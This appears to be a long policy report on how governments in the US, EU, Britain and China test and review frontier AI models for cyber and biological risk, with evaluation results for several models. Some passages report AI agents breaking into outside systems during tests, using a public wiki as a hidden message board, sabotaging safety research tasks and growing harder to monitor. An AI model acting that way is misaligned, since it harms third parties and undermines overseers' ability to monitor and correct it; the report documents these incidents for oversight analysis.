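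Some observers suspected that the administration had singled Anthropic out. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier that year, after it refused to let the military use its models to monitor Americans on a large scale or to run weapons without human control. Just Security argues that the Commerce Department could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat, what a company had to do about it, and whether other models might face the same treatment.

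### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

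OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 partners access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). The Information reported that Sam Altman had told employees the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (relayed by McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI said it would have preferred a different kind of release, but called this a short-term step towards making the model widely available.

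OpenAI's policy did not require the restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that Sol was below the company's Critical cyber threshold. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. OpenAI had also used 700,000 GPU hours to attack its own systems and look for weaknesses.

The administration cited security concerns but had published no threshold or test score that outsiders could use to judge the request. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials were worried about the model's ability or its safeguards, or were just being cautious after the Fable episode.

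CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company permission, but a White House official denied this and said "no such permission is required or granted".

The official was right about the law, since the order bars mandatory preclearance. In practice, OpenAI held back a finished product at the government's request and released it after more government testing. OpenAI would have had difficulty refusing, because Commerce had forced a competitor to switch off its newest models only two weeks earlier.

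### The unpublished August framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework around the order's 1 August deadline. On 4 August, White House staff presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies agreed to the framework.

The order classifies the cyber benchmark and the threshold for a covered model, but not the framework itself. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The administration had still not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) discussed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies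 from sharing models with foreign governments.

Even the companies that attended the August meeting may not have a copy of the final document. Industry had commented on an earlier draft, but attendees could not scan or photograph the final version at the meeting. Axios reported in September that they were essentially working from memory.

People who attended the briefings gave reporters this account of the framework:

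| Subject | Reported rule | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Closed models with state-of-the-art ability and national security risks | The framework does not clearly define either quality |
| Open models | Outside the framework, with no restrictions once released | Some of the models that worry officials most are open |
| Version to submit | As close to release as possible | Less time to act on the results |
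| The developer's staff | Limited access to the model during the review | The company cannot fully use its own model for up to 30 days |
| Security | Protected storage and detailed records of who used the model | Costs that smaller developers may struggle to meet |
| Reviewers | Officials from several offices | No single office is clearly responsible |

The definition reported from the briefings is looser than the one in the order. In the order, Trump told the NSA director to decide which models are covered after measuring their cyber capability. The definition from the briefings depends on terms that officials had not clearly explained. One source told Axios that officials were in effect telling developers they would know a frontier model when they made one. The classified benchmark may still determine in practice which models are covered, but developers cannot work out in advance whether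 theirs will be.

Limits on staff access could address the risk that a model causes harm before its public release, which a pre-release review would otherwise miss. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were running inside OpenAI. However, limits that begin when a nearly finished model reaches the government do not cover the earlier months of training and testing. The framework also contained no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that happen before release.

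### What happened to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest known case of a model going through the new review. Altman confirmed in early September that the government had examined the model. He called the review a "productive process" and stressed that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)).

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters when the model went on sale on 3 September that officials had asked for no changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) explains that this did not amount to an approval. The government had no licence to grant or withhold under the framework, so OpenAI's own classification and safeguards still governed the release.

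The reviewers may have requested no changes because they found OpenAI's safeguards sufficient, because they had too little time, or because they did not test the safeguards closely. Neither Altman nor Brockman said how long the agencies had the model, which version they tested or whether the NSA director had designated it as covered. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes the company's own tests and protections but does not mention the government's review.

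| Model | What the government did | Known basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Ordered a licence for all foreign access | A way around Fable 5's safeguards, and fear of use by foreign military intelligence | Both switched off, some Mythos 5 access after 14 days, Fable 5 back after 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited release | Unspecified security concerns | About 20 partners for 13 days, then public release |
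| GPT-6 Astra | Reviewed the model with OpenAI's consent | OpenAI's voluntary submission | No changes requested |

Agencies have probably examined other models. The official who explained September's request to test before Britain's AISI said this was the policy for every new frontier model. But neither the agencies nor the developers have to announce a review under the order. It is unclear whether Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 were reviewed or, if so, what officials concluded.

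### A light review or a hidden gate

#### The case for the framework

Supporters see the framework as a way to get expert government testing without the delays of a licensing system. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security (IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*). Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised its voluntary design and emphasis on defence, but warned that the framework could become a barrier that favours established companies (ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026)).

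*Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suggests that taking part could also help a developer build credibility with national security agencies and shape the group of trusted partners. Confidentiality makes the arrangement easier for the company to accept, because it is handing over a valuable product that nobody else has seen.

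The Astra review supports the claim that the process is fast. OpenAI released the model within a month of first warning about its cyber ability, and spent much of that time on its own safety work. Even the GPT-5.6 delay was short compared with reviews of drugs or aircraft.

#### The case against it

Critics say the framework amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved this. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, took much the same view, calling the system "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute predicted that the administration's approach would be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's.

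Ropes & Gray says the framework could gradually become compulsory. If all the leading companies take part, a company that stays out may face informal pressure or reputational damage, and customers may come to see participation as a basic standard of care. The firm also notes that the classified criteria do not go through the public comment that normally accompanies federal standards. Foreign developers have another reason to hesitate, because they would be giving an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

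A developer would also find it hard to appeal an informal request, which is less severe than an export-control order but leaves a company that gives in with no formal decision to challenge. A developer could challenge an export-control order in court, as Anthropic's customer did, because Commerce had issued a legal directive.

In its June statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsors a bill on the subject, wants a civilian agency in charge. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says the government's benchmark could be the foundation for mandatory review, and regrets that the order rules out such a review.

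#### Smaller and open-model developers

Smaller developers fear that a private arrangement between officials and the largest companies will shape the market. Companies not invited to the August meeting could not learn the rules, and many with less advanced systems seem likely to remain outside the framework. They also do not know how to become trusted partners, who get the strongest models first.

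Developers of open models are divided over the exemption, which spares them a review and could help them catch up with the leaders. Some told Nolan that customers might choose closed models because those seem to have government approval. These companies were also unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

#### What officials could publish

The critics have the stronger case on secrecy. Attackers could learn something from the test questions but would gain little from knowing how a company submits a model, who reviews it or how long the review takes. Tech Policy Press's *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes keeping the tests classified while publishing a simple measure of computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review.

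The claim that the framework is a licensing system is harder to judge. Nobody has shown that officials used it to stop a release, and Astra passed without changes. But the companies negotiated it with a government that had recently shut down two products, and Lutnick has explicitly kept the option of doing so again. If officials published the date of each review, the version tested and whether they asked for changes, outsiders could begin to see how voluntary the framework is.

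### Biology

The June order's benchmark measures only cyber capability, so under the order's text, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. The reported framework refers more broadly to national security risks, so officials might be able to use it to review such a model, but they have not published a biological threshold.

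CAISI comes closest to filling this gap, because its voluntary agreements let it test models for biological risks before release. Anthropic's promises of 30 June could also help. The company offered designated government partners early access to any model that materially advances capability in areas relevant to national security. The offer is not limited to cyber, and Anthropic said officials could also test the safeguards.

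The government could use export controls in an emergency. Just Security explains that the Commerce Department can privately order a company to get a licence for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, and that it has used this power fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. If the department tried to use it against an AI model that might help make a biological weapon, it would face the same doubt about whether remote access counts as an export.

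## Where law requires testing or reporting

The European Union has the most demanding law on testing AI models for cyberattack and biological weapons capability. California requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety rules, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Britain has no such law, and China's checks before release mostly concern the content of a chatbot's answers.

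A law can require a developer to test a model, let outsiders test it, report the results, or withhold the model if it fails. If a law requires only testing and reporting, a developer can find that its model is dangerous, report this on time and still release the model legally.

| Duty | EU | California | New York, from 2027 | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for these risks | Yes | Only as the developer's own published rules provide | As in California | No | No specific test |
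| Admit outside testers | Usually, under the code of practice, and whenever the Commission demands it | No, but must disclose any use of them | As in California | No | Must assist official inspections |
| Report results | Full report to the AI Office | Public summary | Public summary | No | Safety assessment filed with the regulator |
| Withhold a failing model | Yes, under the code | No | No | No | Yes, if it fails the content checks |

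### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

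The Act doesn't name any cyber or biological test. The details are in a code of practice that independent experts wrote for the Commission and finished in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume a company following the code complies with the Act. Other companies have to prove compliance another way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

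The safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that every signatory must assess, including large-scale cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the developer must define measurable levels, including at least one that the model has not reached, and run evaluations that are at least state of the art. It must also allow a safety margin in case the evaluations don't draw out the model's full capabilities or safeguards fail.

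A signatory may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary. However, the signatory writes the criteria for acceptable risk and is the first to apply them.

The developer must give the AI Office a full report on the model by the day of release. The report includes the evaluation results, at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant evaluation, and the reasons for going ahead. The Office may accept a shorter interim report by that day and the full one up to 15 business days later. The developer normally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

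#### Outside evaluation

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code requires qualified independent evaluators to assess the model unless it is about as safe as one that has already passed, or the developer has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter in biology, where few people are qualified. A developer that uses either exception must justify it to the AI Office.

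The code also requires developers to give outside researchers free access to models after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not normally delay publication of the researchers' findings by more than 30 business days. This is a stronger right to publish than most evaluators have negotiated, but it applies to models already on sale.

Under the code, an evaluator is independent only if it does not depend on the developer financially or operationally. The code sets no limit on the share of an evaluator's income that can come from the developer, so it is unclear how this rule applies to a firm that the developer pays for the evaluation.

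### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The EU postponed other parts of the AI Act this summer, but not these rules.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the Commission's four main powers. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, order a developer to reduce risks or to restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before ordering a restriction, it normally holds talks in which the developer can offer commitments, which the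 Commission can then make binding.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, allows the European Commission to ask for a model's weights (the parameters that make it work), its source code and all the access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did.

When it appoints outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in the previous 12 months. SecureBio, which supplies biological tests to the AI Office and several developers, would have to disclose such contracts. The regulation does not automatically exclude SecureBio for having them, which is sensible because so few organisations can do the work.

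In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A high score on a biological test would not be enough by itself, because having a dangerous ability is not an infringement.

The Commission can also act on an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert about a model (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act (Stieffatre, *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*).

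### How the EU has used its powers in 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models have systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. More than 30 companies received requests. Most were not yet in informal contact with the Office, so this first round was partly a way to reach them.

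In October the Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

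*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal investigations may follow this month or in January. Publicly, the Commission says only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies. In September, a spokesman raised the possibility of recalls, but the Commission has not announced a fine, a restriction or a recall under these powers.

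The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. By then each model had been released to at least some customers.

#### Does the Act cover testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this exemption could cover the summer's incidents, since they happened during tests. The people Bloomberg spoke to thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The code supports their view, because signatories promise to manage risk throughout a model's life, including during development. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, so a court may have to decide whether the Act covers the incidents.

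If the exemption is broad, the EU's duties begin only when a model reaches the market, and any company could use a dangerous model internally for months without breaching them.

The code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI filed a report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but it is unclear whether the report was on time. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the episode weeks before the company confirmed it publicly, and that the Commission would not say when the report arrived. It is also unclear whether misuse of a wiki is serious enough for the deadline to apply.

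Several civil society groups and researchers have told EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify those declarations. That is a fair criticism. The Commission has broad rights of access but needs enough skilled testers to use them. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit alone.

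### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they set thresholds, assess catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators and decide whether to release a model.

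When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. California's law therefore covers internal use more explicitly than the EU's does.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. It excludes information that is publicly available from sources other than AI models, so a developer cannot claim the exclusion because a rival's model gives the same information. It also covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but it might not cover a model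 that greatly helps a human hacker.

California cannot block a release under SB 53. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. The law makes voluntary promises enforceable, but only while they remain in the framework. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if safeguards were not ready, which reduced what California could enforce.

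New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The bill as passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, which was the only provision in either state's law that would have required developers to withhold a model.

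The New York and California laws now differ mainly in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York is also creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, and the state's penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

A company can meet much of the European and Californian law with one set of documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the EU code and also on SB 53.

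### Federal bills

Congress could override the state laws, and President Trump wants it to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. A House bill introduced that September, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, would stop states from regulating AI models for five years. Trump cannot repeal state AI laws by executive order, but in December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and told his advisers to draft a national law to replace them.

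Other bills would create federal duties:

- Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Energy Department in September 2025. Developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced system, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for those that did not.
- Senators Schatz and Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).
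- The bill to write CAISI into law, which the House science committee passed in June, would not by itself oblige a developer to submit a model.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to filling the gap in biological testing, because the Energy Department's laboratories can do classified work on weapons. Any of these bills not enacted by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends. Supporters can reintroduce them in the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

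### Britain and China

British ministers have promised legislation on the most powerful models since 2024, but testing by AISI remains voluntary. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come first. A developer can therefore release a model in Britain without testing it for cyberattack or biological weapons capability, and a developer that does test need not tell the government the results.

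China requires checks before release for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers of these services to complete a safety assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Officials can inspect a service, require technical help from its provider and, in serious cases, order the provider to suspend it.

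A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 explains the assessment and lists 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of privacy. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. These checks measure the model's behaviour rather than its ability. The document also tells developers to pay attention to the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for either.

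The committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) discusses misuse of biological weapons knowledge at more length, but it is guidance. None of these texts requires developers to measure how much a model helps an attacker.

### One model under every regime

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer finds that its new model could significantly help a science graduate make a known biological weapon. It plans to release the model on 1 April. The company is large enough that every law above covers it, has signed the EU code and wants to sell everywhere. The table assumes that the laws stay as they are.

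| Place | Who must be told | By when | Who could stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office | 1 April, or about 22 April for the full report if an interim one arrives on time | The developer, which must hold the model if the risk is unacceptable, and the Commission if it finds a breach |
| California | The public, and the Office of Emergency Services about internal use | 1 April for the public, and the next quarterly summary for the Office | Nobody under SB 53 |
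| New York | The public | 1 April | Nobody under the RAISE Act |
| US government | Nobody, though the developer may volunteer for a review | No deadline | Possibly the Commerce Department, through export controls of doubtful legality |
| Britain | Nobody | No deadline | Nobody under an AI law |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Before public launch | The same regulator, though its checks might miss the problem |

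The developer does not have to tell anyone outside the company about the result on 1 March. Crossing a threshold is not an "incident" under any of these laws, so the short reporting deadlines do not apply. The Commission has the strongest power to stop the model, but it might not learn of the danger until the day of release. If the developer adds classifiers and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable, it can release the model everywhere except perhaps China.

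The deadlines become much shorter if the model causes harm. Suppose the developer learns on 10 May that someone used the model in an attack that seriously injured 60 people. It would have to report to New York by 13 May, and to California and the AI Office by 25 May. California's deadline would fall to 24 hours if the attack still put people in imminent danger, and the EU's would move up to 20 May if anyone had died. If the attack had injured only ten people, the EU deadline would still apply, but the state laws probably wouldn't require a report unless the attack showed that a larger one was likely.

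A legislature could close the gap in March by requiring developers to confidentially notify a regulator within a few days of finding that a model has crossed a threshold. This would take a company little extra work, since it has already done the test, and would give officials a month to examine the safeguards. The requirement might also tempt developers to test less thoroughly or set their thresholds higher, so the law would need to set minimum standards for testing and thresholds.

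## Publishing results, and testing models with open weights

Laws that mandate reports on AI models mostly require a public summary, so testers largely decide how much detail to publish. Releasing the tasks, prompts and records of each run lets other researchers repeat the work and find mistakes. But attackers can learn from the record of a successful attack, and once tasks are public, later models may be trained on the answers, as OpenAI suspected had happened with ExploitBench.

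An attacker learns little from a score alone, beyond a hint about which model to use, but much more from the working details behind it, especially in biology. A software company can fix a flaw before the tester describes it, but a description of how someone overcame a hard step in making a pathogen stays useful to an attacker.

### Between full disclosure and silence

The simplest compromise is to publish a summary score, which lets readers compare models but not judge whether the test was fair. A redacted report keeps the argument and removes sensitive evidence, as METR's report on Anthropic's research did, but the removed parts may be the ones readers most need. In a private briefing, the tester gives the findings only to the developer or to officials. AISI did this when it sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards. Briefings can lead to quick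 repairs, but the public has to rely on the developer's account of what it fixed.

Testers can also publish their method while keeping the test itself secret. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST started a programme that lets developers and researchers measure models on hidden datasets in a secure environment. The programme begins with image analysis in fields such as quantum science, but the same setup would suit hacking tasks or virology questions.

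For most cyber and biology tests, a sensible minimum would be to publish the model version, which safeguards were left on, the number of attempts, the refusal rate and a few tasks no longer in use. None of these would help an attacker much. A second institute could then repeat the test with the tasks still in use and say publicly whether it got the same result.

### CAISI's reported halt

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order on cyber testing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, which relied on unnamed sources, and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would keep testing models and working with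 other agencies. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Senator Budd objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public work on DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked that it work with CAISI, which would publish "to the extent possible".

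Any halt was short, at least for Chinese models. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and released its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's story. It published a joint report with AISI on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on 23 July and an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It is unclear whether officials withdrew the instruction or made an exception for foreign models.

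All three models that CAISI has publicly assessed since June are Chinese. The other main CAISI publications that NIST lists for that period are guidance on handling incidents and on measuring uplift. In October, Scale published a chemistry benchmark with CAISI that covered about 30 leading models, but Scale did the testing. CAISI appears to have last published a report devoted to an American model in December 2024, on OpenAI's o1.

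American models do appear in CAISI's reports for comparison. In December 2025, CAISI compared Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Chinese model from the developer of Kimi K3, with several American models that were already public, and published separate scores for each. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 73.5%, Claude Opus 4 46.9% and Kimi K2 Thinking 40.0%.

CAISI may have ordinary reasons for this pattern. It can download a Chinese open-weight model without asking anyone, whereas American developers give it access to unreleased models and may expect confidentiality. Even so, the public record is lopsided and supports the claim that American AI leads, which officials are keen to make. When NIST released its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear "that American AI dominates". The public learns much less from CAISI about how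 dangerous the leading American models are, and some of what it learns comes from the developers. For example, Anthropic reported that CAISI had found Fable 5's safeguards extremely strong.

AISI publishes more about American models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI released on 1 December with a full paper, covers the institute's hardest simulated network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier range, "The Last Ones", and no planted route for the attacker. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI disclosed that it tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. CAISI could publish this much detail about its results without revealing anything about the NSA's classified benchmark.

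### What outsiders could not verify in system cards

For most American models, the developer's system card is the fullest public evidence. In June 2026, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four of its earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They did not test the models, which Anthropic had switched off at the time because of the export controls.

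Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card. Some depend on Anthropic's own testing software or methods, and others on very large computing budgets or on configurations that the public cannot use. It also reports similar practices across the industry.

Developers could make some of their results easier to check by publishing their testing software and the cost of each run. Results from models with their safeguards turned off are harder to check, because a developer can't give everyone access to such a model. Only trusted testers can repeat those tests, which is another reason for government institutes to publish what they find.

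Simula also found that Anthropic had added a safeguard that weakens the model on advanced tasks without notifying users. An outside tester using the public version could therefore record a low score and mistake it for a limit of the model.

The Simula researchers' other main criticism was that Anthropic had placed declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline. In AISI's tests, for example, which Anthropic reported in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The researchers also said Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test material that had leaked into the training data. But Anthropic still disclosed more about such leaks, and about how its models compared with competitors', than OpenAI or Google did. Critics can find more faults when a company discloses more, so the number of faults found in a card is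 a poor measure of its quality.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. The developer can no longer respond to a worrying test result by improving a classifier or restricting the release. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 a month after the model became available to download.

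Some developers offer a model through their own service for a short time before publishing its weights. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 this way on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before that date. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI had the power to make Moonshot delay publishing the weights.

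The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They used the benchmark ExploitBench and a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The table combines their results with the more exact scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Leading US models, average | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
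| Flaws that let the model run code of its own choosing, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3's 32% came from stages short of running its own code, such as triggering a flaw. It did not run its own code on any of the 41 tasks, which is good evidence of a large gap, though its true success rate at this could still be as high as about 7%.

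Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. AISI had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview in April, although Mythos Preview succeeded more often.

The safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or attacks on the network. The American models had their system-level safeguards off during the tests, but an ordinary attacker would face those safeguards, which are meant to block such requests. The 44-point gap on ExploitBench therefore overstates how much more the attacker would get from the American model.

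The institutes also placed the models on a combined scale, on which a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task. A model 400 points above one that solves half the tasks would solve about 91% of them. Kimi K3's position was less certain than the others' because it was based on ExploitBench alone.

The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at other work because of distillation, or training on another model's answers. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Fable's answers would have seen few examples of advanced hacking. The theory fits the July scores but is unproven, and Moonshot's next model soon narrowed the gap.

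### How far open models trail closed ones

In July, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It matched each open model with earlier closed models that performed similarly and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched the best closed models of February on AISI's narrow tasks. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gave the second comparison less weight because it had few networks to test on.

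The main objection is that AISI did not tune its prompts and tools to the open models. AISI accepts that this probably made them look slightly weaker than they are. The tests could underestimate by more what the models can do for a skilled attacker, who can retrain an open model on hacking tasks and run it for as long as they can afford to.

Open models are also cheaper. One attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. But extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on this network than a closed model seven months older.

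Other estimates fall in or near the same range. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and in general ability to a model six months older. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier on general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI to estimate the gap for GLM-5.3, released in August.

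AISI updated its own figures in December. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's newest model with one Anthropic released only to vetted users in June. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in October and published the weights in November.

| Estimate | Open model | What it measures | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
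| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
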